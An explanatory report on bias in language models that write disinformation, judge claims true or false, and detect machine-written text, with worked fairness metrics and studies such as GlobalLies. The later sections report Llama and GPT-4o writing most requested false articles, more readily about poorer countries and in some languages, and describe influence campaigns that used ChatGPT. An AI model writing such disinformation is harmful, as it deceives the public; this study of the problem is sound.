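# Bias amplification by language models in producing and detecting disinformation

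## What does it mean for a language model to amplify a bias?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each word is to appear in a text, given the words around it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large models of this kind. Developers train them on text written by people, which covers some countries, languages and groups of people far more fully than others and repeats stereotypes about many of them. A trained model picks up these imbalances and may copy them at roughly their original size. Bias amplification occurs when the model's output shows a larger imbalance between groups than the data or the earlier model it came from.

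The difference matters for disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Propagandists use language models to write it, and platforms, fact-checkers and schools use them to judge what other people have written. Misinformation is false content whatever the intent. If a forger spreads disinformation by releasing a fake document, a reader who believes it and passes it on spreads misinformation.

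### From predicting words to giving verdicts

The first stage of training is pre-training, on a very large general body of text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Some models instead predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Either way, a model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose "she" follows a certain phrase about nurses 80 percent of the time and "he" 20 percent. The best possible prediction gives "she" a probability of 80 percent and "he" 20 percent, which reproduces the imbalance exactly.

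A language model can amplify a bias partly because of how a program chooses words from the model's probabilities. If the model gives "she" a probability of 80 percent, a program that always picks the most likely word will write "she" every time. Chatbots usually draw words at random according to their probabilities, but often with a setting that favors the more likely ones, which amplifies the bias to a lesser degree.

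The two main ways to turn such a model into a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, are prompting and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts for one task. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 46,781 English texts. The task was to identify which demographic groups, if any, each text demeaned. For prompting, they gave a chatbot-style model a written policy that described the task and the categories, sometimes with a few solved examples similar to the text in question. For fine-tuning, they added nine outputs to a pre-trained model, one for each characteristic such as gender or religion, and trained it on texts that people had labeled.

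Each of those outputs is a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's confidence that the label applies. The classifier flags every text that scores above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the number of texts flagged wrongly, but the classifier then misses more texts that should be flagged. If texts that shouldn't be flagged tend to score higher when they come from one group of writers than from another, a single threshold will wrongly flag a larger share of the first group's texts.

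### Writing falsehoods, judging truth, judging authorship

Language models have three roles in this field that people often confuse. They write disinformation on request. As veracity classifiers, they label a claim or article true or false. As AI-text detectors, they estimate whether a machine wrote a text, usually by choosing between human and machine, according to the survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024).

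News can be true or false whether a human or a machine wrote it. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore sorts news into four kinds, real or fake and human-written or machine-written. A veracity classifier should pass a chatbot's faithful paraphrase of an accurate report and flag a celebrity divorce story that a gossip writer made up and wrote without AI. An AI-text detector should do the reverse, because it checks only whether a machine wrote the text.

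In practice, veracity classifiers have confused whether a text is false with whether a machine wrote it. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) tested several on political and celebrity news and found near-perfect accuracy on machine-written fakes but much worse accuracy on human-written ones. It suggests that the classifiers had learned to rely on stylistic traces of machine text. *Adapting Fake News Detection* found a gap in the same direction even in classifiers trained without any machine-written fakes. Those models are three years old and their exact scores are out of date, but a classifier that treats machine style as a sign of falsehood still lets through fakes written by people and risks flagging true stories that someone tidied up with a chatbot.

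Unaided readers may be no better at judging authorship. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated news fragments separately for source and authenticity, and their source ratings did not differ significantly between human and machine text. But about 98 percent of the fragments were machine-written, so the study had very few human-written ones for comparison and could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

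### Two campaigns from October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one such campaign from Russia and one from Iran.

Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the Russian operators ran a sham research body called the Social Research Center. The center recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they worked for. These employees seem to have produced most of its original content themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for other material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough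 to draw fact-checks and official denials. They also used it to write updates for their bosses, according to Huo in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and draft pitches to editors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in roughly a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

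OpenAI judged that both campaigns looked much like elaborate operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier, though the company sees only what happens on its own service. The case still shows that knowing whether AI wrote a text reveals little about whether it is part of a deception. A perfect AI-text detector would have correctly classified the center's research as human work and missed the deception around it. On the Iranian articles, it might have picked up the polishing, but that would not have told an editor whether the claims were true. An honest freelancer in Tehran who uses a chatbot to fix their English would send that editor prose with the same traces. If detectors treat such writers unequally, they harm people who have nothing to hide.

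### Measuring amplification: the cooking pictures

Researchers can measure amplification by subtracting an imbalance in the baseline from the same imbalance in the model's output. A positive result means that the model amplified the bias, and a negative one that it dampened it. A result of zero means that the model reproduced the bias and, as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out, is still exactly as biased as the labels.

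The first well-known measurement used photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, worked with a dataset that pairs each picture with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity they computed a bias score, where c counts pictures:

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

Women did the cooking in 67 percent of the training pictures of cooking, so the score for cooking was 0.67. The researchers trained a model, ran it on new pictures, and computed a score of 0.84 from its predictions, an amplification of 0.17. This calculation assumes that the new pictures resemble the training pictures, so that a model that reproduced the bias without amplifying it would have scored near 0.67.

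Cooking was a striking but atypical case. Across 212 verbs, the mean amplification was 0.050, and only 45.75 percent of the verbs showed any. The mean was higher, at 0.072, for verbs that already leaned strongly toward one gender (a score above 0.7). This fits the nurse example above, since a model without clear evidence about a picture gains accuracy by guessing the majority answer. In a second dataset, where the task was to name objects, the mean amplification was 0.036.

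In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the predictions on the object dataset and found two problems. One was that the formula doesn't account for the overall ratio of men to women. It counts ovens as male-leaning because men appear in 56 percent of the pictures that contain an oven. But the dataset has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men are less common in pictures with ovens than in other pictures. The trained model associated ovens with women even more strongly than the dataset did, and the formula scored this as a reduction in bias.

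The other problem was the threshold. The model labeled 75.6 percent of the people as men when the true share was 71.2 percent. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold until the predicted share matched the expected one, and the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction procedure had only reduced it to 0.021. On this dataset, then, nearly all of the amplification by that measure came from the choice of threshold.

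The choice of baseline can be just as misleading. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studied Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Across 62 occupations, its pictures seemed to be 12.57 percentage points more lopsided by gender than the training pictures. But captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, and the test prompts never mentioned it. For example, 68 percent of the training captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. When the researchers compared the output only with training pictures whose captions had no gender words and resembled the prompts, the figure dropped to 4.35 points, so about two thirds of the apparent amplification had come from differences between the captions and the prompts.

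### Unequal errors and reversed biases

Unequal error rates differ from amplification, although a classifier can have both. In an example adapted from Wang and Russakovsky, 30 of 40 pictures of women show the woman painting, and 10 of 40 pictures of men show the man painting. The gap in the data is 75 percent minus 25 percent, or 50 percentage points. Two classifiers both correctly classify every picture of a man.

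- Classifier A labels all 40 women as painting. The gap grows to 75 points.
- Classifier B labels only 20 women as painting, all of them correctly. The gap shrinks to 25 points.

Each classifier is wrong about 10 of the 40 women and none of the men, so its accuracy is 75 percent on women and 100 percent on men. By that measure, both are worse for women, but only A amplifies the bias.

Authors also use "amplification" for things that this definition leaves out. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) examined a model trained on hospital notes and counted a finding as amplification when the difference between groups in the model's predictions was the reverse of the difference in the notes. "Refused" appeared about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, yet the model gave the word a lower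 probability for Black women than for white men. Of 32 significant findings, 21 were reversals. They are good evidence that a model can depart from its data, but they don't show it enlarging a bias.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues more broadly that studies typically find effects in model output exaggerated relative to both the training data and the humans who produced it. These two baselines can give different answers. People surveyed today may be less prejudiced than the decades of text a model was trained on, and a model that reproduced that text faithfully would then seem to amplify prejudice when compared with those people.

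### What each task would need

| Task | Imbalance in the output | Baseline for "amplified" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing disinformation | How often the model writes a false article on request, or how slanted its text is, by country or group | The slant of comparable training text, or the behavior of the earlier model before fine-tuning |
| Judging truth | Share of claims that the model labels false, by speaker | Share that the training labels mark as false, for comparable claims by the same kinds of speakers |
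| Judging authorship | Share of texts that the detector flags, by group of writers | Share marked as machine-written in its training labels, or the gap already present in the language model whose scores it uses |

These baselines are often hard to get. A model's readiness to write a false article has no obvious counterpart in web text, so the natural comparison is with the earlier model, but makers of commercial chatbots mostly keep both the text and the earlier model private. A veracity classifier made only by prompting a model has no task-specific training labels to compare against. Some detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model, and these amplify a bias if their verdicts separate two groups of writers more sharply than the perplexity scores already did. Without such a comparison, finding that a detector flags one group's honest essays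 more often shows only that its error rates are unequal, which can be just as harmful to the people concerned as amplification.

Bias can enter or grow at several points between the first training text and the final verdict:

- In the training text, stereotypes take hold early: *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that measured biases emerge early in pre-training and then level off.
- Human labels carry the judgments of whoever wrote them, and Majumdar and colleagues found bias against Arabs filed under race in one dataset and under religion in another.
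- Safety training, the later stage that teaches a chatbot what to refuse and how to answer, can teach it to refuse or to criticize unevenly.
- A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in verdicts.
- Repeated training on text from earlier models can compound a slant, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found for political bias in GPT-2, a small older model.

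Researchers disagree about which training stage matters most, partly because they measure different biases. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* used standard tests of social stereotypes. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested which side models took in geopolitical disputes. It traced that bias to post-training, the stages after pre-training, and found that the language of the prompt could increase it. Cleaner training text might well reduce stereotypes but do little to change whose military action a chatbot calls justified.

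## How is unequal treatment by a classifier measured?

Suppose that two groups of students each hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and their school runs all 2,000 through an AI-text detector. The results are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written and flagged (true positives, TP) | 90 | 90 |
| Machine-written and missed (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 10 |
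| Human-written and flagged (false positives, FP) | 9 | 90 |
| Human-written and passed (true negatives, TN) | 891 | 810 |

The detector is right about 98 percent of group A's essays and 90 percent of group B's, which may not sound like much of a gap. Yet it flags ten times as many honest essays in group B. What a measure picks up depends on which of these counts it divides by which:

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Group A | Group B |
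| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the machine-written essays does the detector flag? | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of the honest essays does it flag? | 1% | 10% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of its flags are right? | 91% | 50% |
| Flagged share | (TP + FP) / all essays | What share of all essays does it flag? | 9.9% | 18% |

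A fairness condition requires one or more of these numbers to match across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) compared three such conditions. Below, Y = 1 means an essay is machine-written, Ŷ = 1 means the detector flags it, and the vertical bar means "given".

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B). The flagged shares must match. Here they don't (9.9 and 18 percent).
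- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B). The TPRs must match, and here they do.
- Equalized odds: the TPRs and the FPRs must both match. Here the FPRs differ by 9 percentage points.

So this detector satisfies equal opportunity while flagging honest students in group B ten times as often. The name is misleading for this detector because Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and the condition protects people who deserve to be approved. When a flag harms the person flagged, people with Y = 0 need the protection, and the corresponding condition is an equal FPR.

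Hardt and colleagues point out that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity by judging one group carefully and the other carelessly. For example, a detector could flag 99 essays in group A on good evidence and 99 in group B at random. Even a perfect detector would violate demographic parity if one group handed in more machine-written essays than the other.

### Changing only the name

The flip rate works differently, because it needs no information about which answers are correct. A researcher gives a model the same item twice, changes only a group cue, and counts how often the label changes. For N items with labels ŷ under cues g and g′:

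flip rate = (number of items where ŷ under g ≠ ŷ under g′) / N

*Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) uses political statements as items and the speaker's job title, for example "Congressman" or "Congresswoman", as the cue. It separates instability (how often verdicts change) from direction (whether the changes favor one group). Suppose a veracity classifier judges 1,000 claims, and switching the speaker from male to female turns 60 verdicts from true to false and 60 from false to true. The flip rate is 12 percent, which makes the model unreliable for everyone, but it labels as many claims false as before, so the demographic parity gap is zero. If 110 verdicts turn to false and 10 turn to true, the flip rate is still 12 percent, but women are at a disadvantage because their claims get 100 more "false" labels per 1,000 than the same claims attributed to men.

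A flip rate also needs a baseline. Chatbots' word choice is partly random, so some verdicts would change even if the researcher sent the same prompt twice. Only flips beyond that number show an effect of the cue.

The method doesn't work well for essays. A researcher can swap a job title without changing the claim, but can't turn a native speaker's essay into a learner's without changing the words the detector evaluates. Studies of AI-text detectors therefore mostly compare writing by different people, who may also differ in other ways.

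### Why the measures conflict

The choice between these measures became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 percent of white ones, and when the rates differ like this, a rating that is equally likely to be right for both groups will generally have different error rates for each.

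The proof is short. Let p be the base rate, which for a detector is the share of texts that are machine-written. Correct flags then make up p × TPR of all texts, and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags. Solving for the FPR gives:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, unless precision is 100 percent, in which case both FPRs are zero.

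The essays illustrate this if group A still has 100 machine-written ones but group B has 300, and the detector must have a TPR and a precision of 90 percent in both. In group A, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 10 of the 900 honest essays, an FPR of 1.1 percent. In group B, it catches 270 and wrongly flags 30 of the 700 honest essays, an FPR of 4.3 percent. An honest student in group B is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

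The school can't equalize precision, FPR and TPR across the two groups all at once. If it insists on equal precision and brings group B's FPR down to 1.1 percent, group B's TPR falls to about 23 percent, so the detector misses more than three quarters of that group's machine-written essays. If it equalizes the FPRs and TPRs instead, precision rises to about 97 percent in group B, against 90 percent in group A, which seems a much smaller sacrifice. Chouldechova also leans toward letting precision differ, at least in some cases.

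That result concerns yes-or-no decisions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar one for the scores behind them. Applied to essays, its first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 70 percent of the essays with a score of 70 percent are machine-written. The other two are that honest essays have the same average score in both groups, and that machine-written essays do too. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The theorem also covers human judges, so a school can't avoid the conflict by having teachers estimate the probabilities.

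The impossibility result doesn't excuse the gap in the original example, because the detector's two groups had the same base rate. With precision and TPR at 90 percent in both groups, base rates alone would produce FPRs of 1 and 10 percent only if about 9 percent of group A's essays and 50 percent of group B's were machine-written. Anyone who cites the impossibility result to defend such a gap should have evidence that the base rates differ that much.

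### When a flag leads to an accusation

If a flag leads to an accusation, the FPR is the most important measure to compare across groups, because it is the risk that an honest person runs. Chouldechova makes the link exact for a simple policy in which people above the threshold get a harsh penalty and everyone else a mild one. Among the innocent, the difference between the groups' average penalties is

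(harsh penalty − mild penalty) × (FPR of group B − FPR of group A)

If a flagged student loses 20 marks, honest students in the original example lose an average of 0.2 marks in group A and 2 marks in group B. The group B average comes from 90 honest students who lose 20 marks each, while the others lose none.

The FPR is also easier to measure than precision. A school can estimate it from essays that it knows people wrote, such as those from before chatbots existed. Precision depends on how many essays are machine-written, which the school doesn't know. If only 10 essays in 1,000 were machine-written, a detector with group A's error rates would make 9 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones, so its precision would drop from 91 percent to under 50 percent.

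Precision still matters to a teacher who has one flagged essay and needs to know how likely the flag is to be correct. In group B, that probability is 50 percent, which is too low to justify punishing a student.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject equal error rates as a test of fairness. They argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a school is deciding whether to accuse a student of cheating, a wrong accusation is 19 times as bad as missing a student who cheated, and correct decisions bring no extra benefit. The school should then accuse the student only if the probability of cheating is at least 19 / (19 + 1), or 95 percent.

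Under such a rule, error rates usually differ because groups differ in how many of their members lie far above or below the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem infra-marginality. A group's FPR may be higher because the group faces a lower threshold, which is discrimination, or only because its base rate is higher, and the FPR alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Forcing the rates to match means treating some people with the same risk differently. With data from the COMPAS dispute and a common threshold of 25 percent risk as the starting point, the optimal thresholds that equalize FPRs are 17 percent for one racial group and 31 percent for the other.

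A classifier can reach equal FPRs by becoming less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of Black defendants until their FPR matched that of white defendants, and the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The AUC is the probability that a random person who reoffends gets a higher score than a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An FPR can also fall without helping anyone. If group B's teachers ran another 900 honest pieces through the detector and it flagged none of them, the group's FPR would drop from 10 to 5 percent, but the same 90 students would still be falsely accused.

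These are good reasons not to treat an equal FPR as proof of fairness, but they are weaker as a defense of AI-text detectors, because the argument for a single threshold assumes that a score means the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that it may not. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and ignoring this difference treats women unfairly. If plain, predictable prose is weaker evidence of machine writing when it comes from a language learner, then using a single threshold means accusing learners on weaker evidence.

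Calibration isn't a sufficient test either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases every applicant's risk score only on their zip code. The scores can be perfectly calibrated even though the bank denies loans to creditworthy people in poor neighborhoods. Similarly, a detector that gave every essay the average score for its school would pass a calibration test but flag honest students' essays because of what their classmates did.

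### Every rate belongs to a threshold

The numbers in the worked example all hold at one threshold. Suppose the school raises it until the detector flags 1 honest essay in group A and 9 in group B, and still catches 60 of the 100 machine-written ones in each. The FPRs are then about 0.1 and 1 percent. The gap has shrunk from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but an honest student in group B is still nine times as likely to be flagged. A vendor could advertise a gap of under one point while a critic reported a ninefold difference, and both would be correct. If the school raises the threshold until the detector flags nothing, the detector satisfies equalized odds perfectly but catches no machine-written essays.

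A claim that one detector is fairer than another can't be interpreted without knowing the threshold used for each. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) tested 16 detectors on student essays and looked for the threshold at which each would wrongly flag human texts as often as it missed machine texts. This is a reasonable way to compare very different detectors, but a school that feared false accusations would choose a much stricter threshold, where the gaps between groups could be smaller, larger or reversed.

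It helps to report results over a range of thresholds. ProPublica's critics objected that it had counted COMPAS scores above 4 out of 10 as high-risk when 7 would have been a better cutoff, and Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at both. The AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can hide unequal error rates. In the COMPAS data, it was almost the same for Black and white defendants (0.76 and 0.75) despite the very different FPRs. Equalized odds hold at every threshold only when both groups have the same distribution of scores among honest texts and the same distribution among machine-written ones.

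### Averages hide subgroups

Group B's FPR of 10 percent may be an average of very different rates within the group. For example, if 300 of its 900 honest essays come from recent immigrants, the detector might flag 75 of those (25 percent) but only 15 of the other 600 (2.5 percent). An audit that compared only A with B would then understate the immigrants' risk by more than half.

Measuring bias one trait at a time can easily miss bias against people with particular combinations of traits. Stowe and colleagues first looked at gender, race, English-learner status and family income separately, and concluded that bias by race and gender was minimal. They withdrew that conclusion after splitting the essays into all 16 combinations of these traits.

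Splitting the data into small groups gives noisy estimates. Stowe and colleagues' collection has 208 essays by Native American students, and an FPR of 10 percent measured on that many essays has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. More groups also mean more tests, and some will show a difference by chance. With 16 subgroups and 16 detectors there are 256 comparisons, and at the usual 1 percent level two or three would look significant even if every detector were fair. Stowe and colleagues therefore divided the 1 percent by 256, a standard safeguard called the Bonferroni correction. The correction makes real differences in small groups even harder to detect, so a finding of "no significant bias" against a small group may be only weak evidence that the detector treats that group fairly.

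### Is it the group or the length of the essay?

Suppose the detector never flags long human-written essays but flags 12 percent of short ones in both groups. Group A's human-written essays include 75 short ones, and group B's include 750. The detector then wrongly flags 9 essays in group A and 90 in group B, as in the original example, but the difference comes entirely from essay length. Length is a confound, a factor that differs between the groups and affects the result.

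Dayanik, Vu and Padó (2022), in *Bias Identification and Attribution in NLP Models With Regression and Effect Sizes*, criticize bias research for comparing two groups and stopping there. They recommend regression, which estimates the effect of several factors at once. For a yes-or-no result such as a flag, the usual form is logistic regression:

P(flag) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × length + b₃ × perplexity), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

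The coefficient b₁ measures how much the odds of a flag differ between groups for texts of the same length and perplexity. In the worked example, the odds are 9 to 891 in group A and 90 to 810 in group B, so group B's are 11 times as high. Adding length to the regression would lower that ratio to 1, because short essays are flagged at the same rate in both groups. In real cases, controls tend to remove only part of the difference. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she controlled for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

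The method has difficulty separating the effects of factors that overlap too much, and can't do so if, for example, nearly all of the short essays come from group B. A common check is the variance inflation factor, VIF = 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of one factor's variation that the others predict. Dayanik and colleagues recommend a closer look above 2.5 and treat a VIF of 4, where the other factors predict 75 percent of the variation, as severe. Stowe and colleagues report that all of their VIFs were below 4.

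Choosing the controls requires judgment. Many detectors flag a text because it has low perplexity. If language learners write more predictable English, then perplexity is how their status leads to a flag, and controlling for it removes part of the effect under study. A group coefficient of zero in such a regression means that the detector treats equally predictable texts alike, but honest learners may still face a different risk of being flagged than honest native speakers. The same applies to controlling for length, since the 90 students in group B are accused whatever the cause. Controls help to explain a gap and suggest how to fix it, for instance by refusing to judge short texts, but the unadjusted FPRs show which group is wrongly flagged more often.

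### Large effects and merely significant ones

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a detector wrongly flags 1.0 percent of 20,000 essays from one group and 1.3 percent of 20,000 from another, the difference is significant at the 1 percent level, though it amounts to 3 extra wrong flags per 1,000 essays. Stowe and colleagues had 41,743 essays, so they needed a way to tell which of their many significant effects were large.

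Dominance analysis measures how important each factor is in predicting an outcome. *Using Dominance Analysis to Determine Predictor Importance in Logistic Regression* (Azen and Traxel, 2009) adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes. The researcher fits a separate regression for every possible combination of factors and measures each one's fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the factors don't help to predict the outcome and rises as they help more. A factor's importance is the average amount by which adding it improves the fit.

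*Exploring predictors' importance in binomial logistic regressions*, a tutorial by Soares (2025), uses the example of where a bird species lives on a small island, with six factors that give 64 possible combinations. Remoteness alone gives a pseudo-R² of 0.274, and distance from the coast alone gives 0.125. Because remote places tend to be far from the coast, distance adds only 0.015 once remoteness is in the model. Averaged over all the combinations, remoteness contributes 0.122, altitude 0.042 and slope 0.012. Remoteness therefore contributes about three times as much as altitude, even though altitude has a much smaller p-value (0.00007, against 0.002 for remoteness).

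Stowe and colleagues counted an effect as meaningful only if it was significant and made up more than 5 percent of the total importance, and 12 of their 64 combinations of detector and trait met both criteria. The 5 percent threshold is a convention, and it is a share of the variation the regression explains, which may be small. An effect's share also depends on the other factors in the model, as Soares notes, so including perplexity can shrink the share attributed to English-learner status. A factor that applies to few people also tends to get a smaller share, because it can't do much to improve the overall fit. Even if a detector flagged most of the 208 essays by Native American students, that would explain very little of the variation across all 41,743 essays.

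## Do models write false stories more readily about some countries and in some languages?

The misinformation generation rate is the share of requests for a false article that a model fulfills. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, measured it for 195 countries in eight languages. When asked in English, Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, wrote 65.6 percent of the false articles requested about the US and 83.3 percent of those about Eswatini, a small kingdom in southern Africa.

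The GlobalLies dataset starts from false claims that spread in 2025 in the US, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. For each region, a team member from there collected 50 to 60 claims that fact-checkers had debunked and rewrote each as a request for an article. The team then translated all 440 requests by hand, so that each exists in Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu.

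In the first experiment, the researchers sent these requests to Llama and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Native speakers labeled each model's 3,520 responses as complied or refused, and they agreed 97 percent of the time on a trial sample of 100. Both models generally refused most often in English and when the claims came from the US. GPT-4o wrote 77 percent of the requested false articles about Cameroon in English, 93 percent in French and all of them in Urdu. For Nigeria, Llama wrote 69 percent in English and all of them in Nepali.

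The comparison between languages is fair because the requests are translations of one another, but the comparison between regions is weaker because each region contributed different claims. In a later experiment in English, Llama wrote 41 percent of the false articles requested about public figures and 58 percent about politicians, but 86 percent about nationalities and 88 percent about religious groups. A model that treated all regions alike would therefore still have a lower rate for a region whose rumors mostly concern named people.

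### The same claims about every country

To separate the effect of the country from that of the claim, Khan and colleagues turned each request into a template with a blank for the country, city, person or group. They filled the blanks with 6,867 names from around the world and had Llama respond to 669,280 requests. In English, the rates for the UK (65.9 percent) and Australia (65.2 percent) were close to the US rate, while those for São Tomé and Príncipe (82.1 percent) and Yemen (82.0 percent) were just below Eswatini's. Two other models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Google's Gemma3-27B, also had their lowest rates for North America.

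Filling in a template can produce a true claim by accident. Two of the researchers checked 50 filled-in requests and agreed that only 2 could be read as true, so such accidents probably explain little of the pattern.

The researchers compared the rates with the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income on a scale from 0 to 1. They used it as a rough stand-in for how much text about a country a model has seen. In English the correlation was -0.355, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 5 × 10⁻⁷) but is modest, with the index accounting for about 13 percent of the variation between countries. The fitted line falls only about 5 percentage points from the least developed countries to the most developed, so most of the 18-point gap between the US and Eswatini must have other causes.

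The results differ by language. The last column shows how many of the requests were flagged as unsafe by Llama Guard 3, a safety filter discussed below.

| Language | Lowest rate for any country | Highest rate for any country | Correlation with HDI | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 63.4% | 83.3% | -0.35 | 42.6% |
| French | 55.7% | 74.9% | -0.42 | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 82.6% | 93.4% | -0.28 | 33.8% |
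| Arabic | 70.9% | 84.3% | -0.20 | 46.7% |
| Igbo | 64.7% | 80.9% | -0.15 | 9.1% |
| Nepali | 73.0% | 87.3% | -0.10 (not significant) | 42.2% |
| Urdu | 60.2% | 78.8% | -0.05 (not significant) | 50.3% |
| Farsi | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.01 (not significant) | 31.9% |

The link with development is clear in English, French, Turkish and Arabic, weak in Igbo, and undetectable in the other three languages. The zero in Farsi looks more like a data error than evidence that one country is fully protected.

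Llama labeled its own 669,280 responses because there were too many for people to read. This is less worrying than a model grading the quality of its own writing, because the judge only had to recognize refusals. Llama's labels matched the human labels from the first experiment 89.9 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's matched about as often (90.1 percent). If the judge mislabels a share e of both refusals and completed articles in every country, the measured gap between two countries is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. If e were 10 percent, for example, a measured gap of 18 points would mean a true gap of about 22. But if the error rate varied by country, it could create differences that don't exist, and the researchers reported the judge's accuracy by language but not by country.

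The rates by language are less reliable. Human readers found that Llama complied with more than 97 percent of the Nepali requests for every region, yet in the large experiment no country's rate in Nepali exceeded 87.3 percent. Perhaps the filled-in claims led to more refusals, or perhaps the judge misread Nepali articles. The judges were also notably less accurate in Igbo. The human labels are better evidence for comparing languages. Khan and colleagues found no significant tendency for languages with less text in a large public training collection to have higher rates, but eight languages are too few to rule one out.

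### Unequal protection or missing knowledge?

One explanation for the gap between countries is that Llama is more willing to write an article about some of them even when it recognizes the claim as false. Another is that it refuses whenever it recognizes a falsehood, but recognizes fewer of them about Eswatini than about the US. Plausibility also matters, since an invented outbreak of a tropical disease is easier to believe about some countries than others.

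Llama fulfilled nearly all of the 400 requests in GlobalLies that were based on true claims, so a general tendency to refuse requests about the US would not explain its refusals. Something in the false claims must have triggered them, although that could be the claims' inflammatory tone as well as their falsehood.

Llama has less knowledge of some regions than of others. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, asked it to judge 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions and half of them true. It was right about 96 percent of the North American statements and 67 percent of the African ones. When they supplied the relevant article, its accuracy was at least 97 percent for every region, so it could use the evidence. When they let it search Wikipedia instead, it did worse than with no help, at 58 percent for Africa and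 93 percent for North America. Llama also accepted false statements more often than it rejected true ones, calling 89 of the 300 false statements true and 11 of the 300 true ones false. If a model mistakes a false claim for a true one, it has no factual reason to refuse to write about it.

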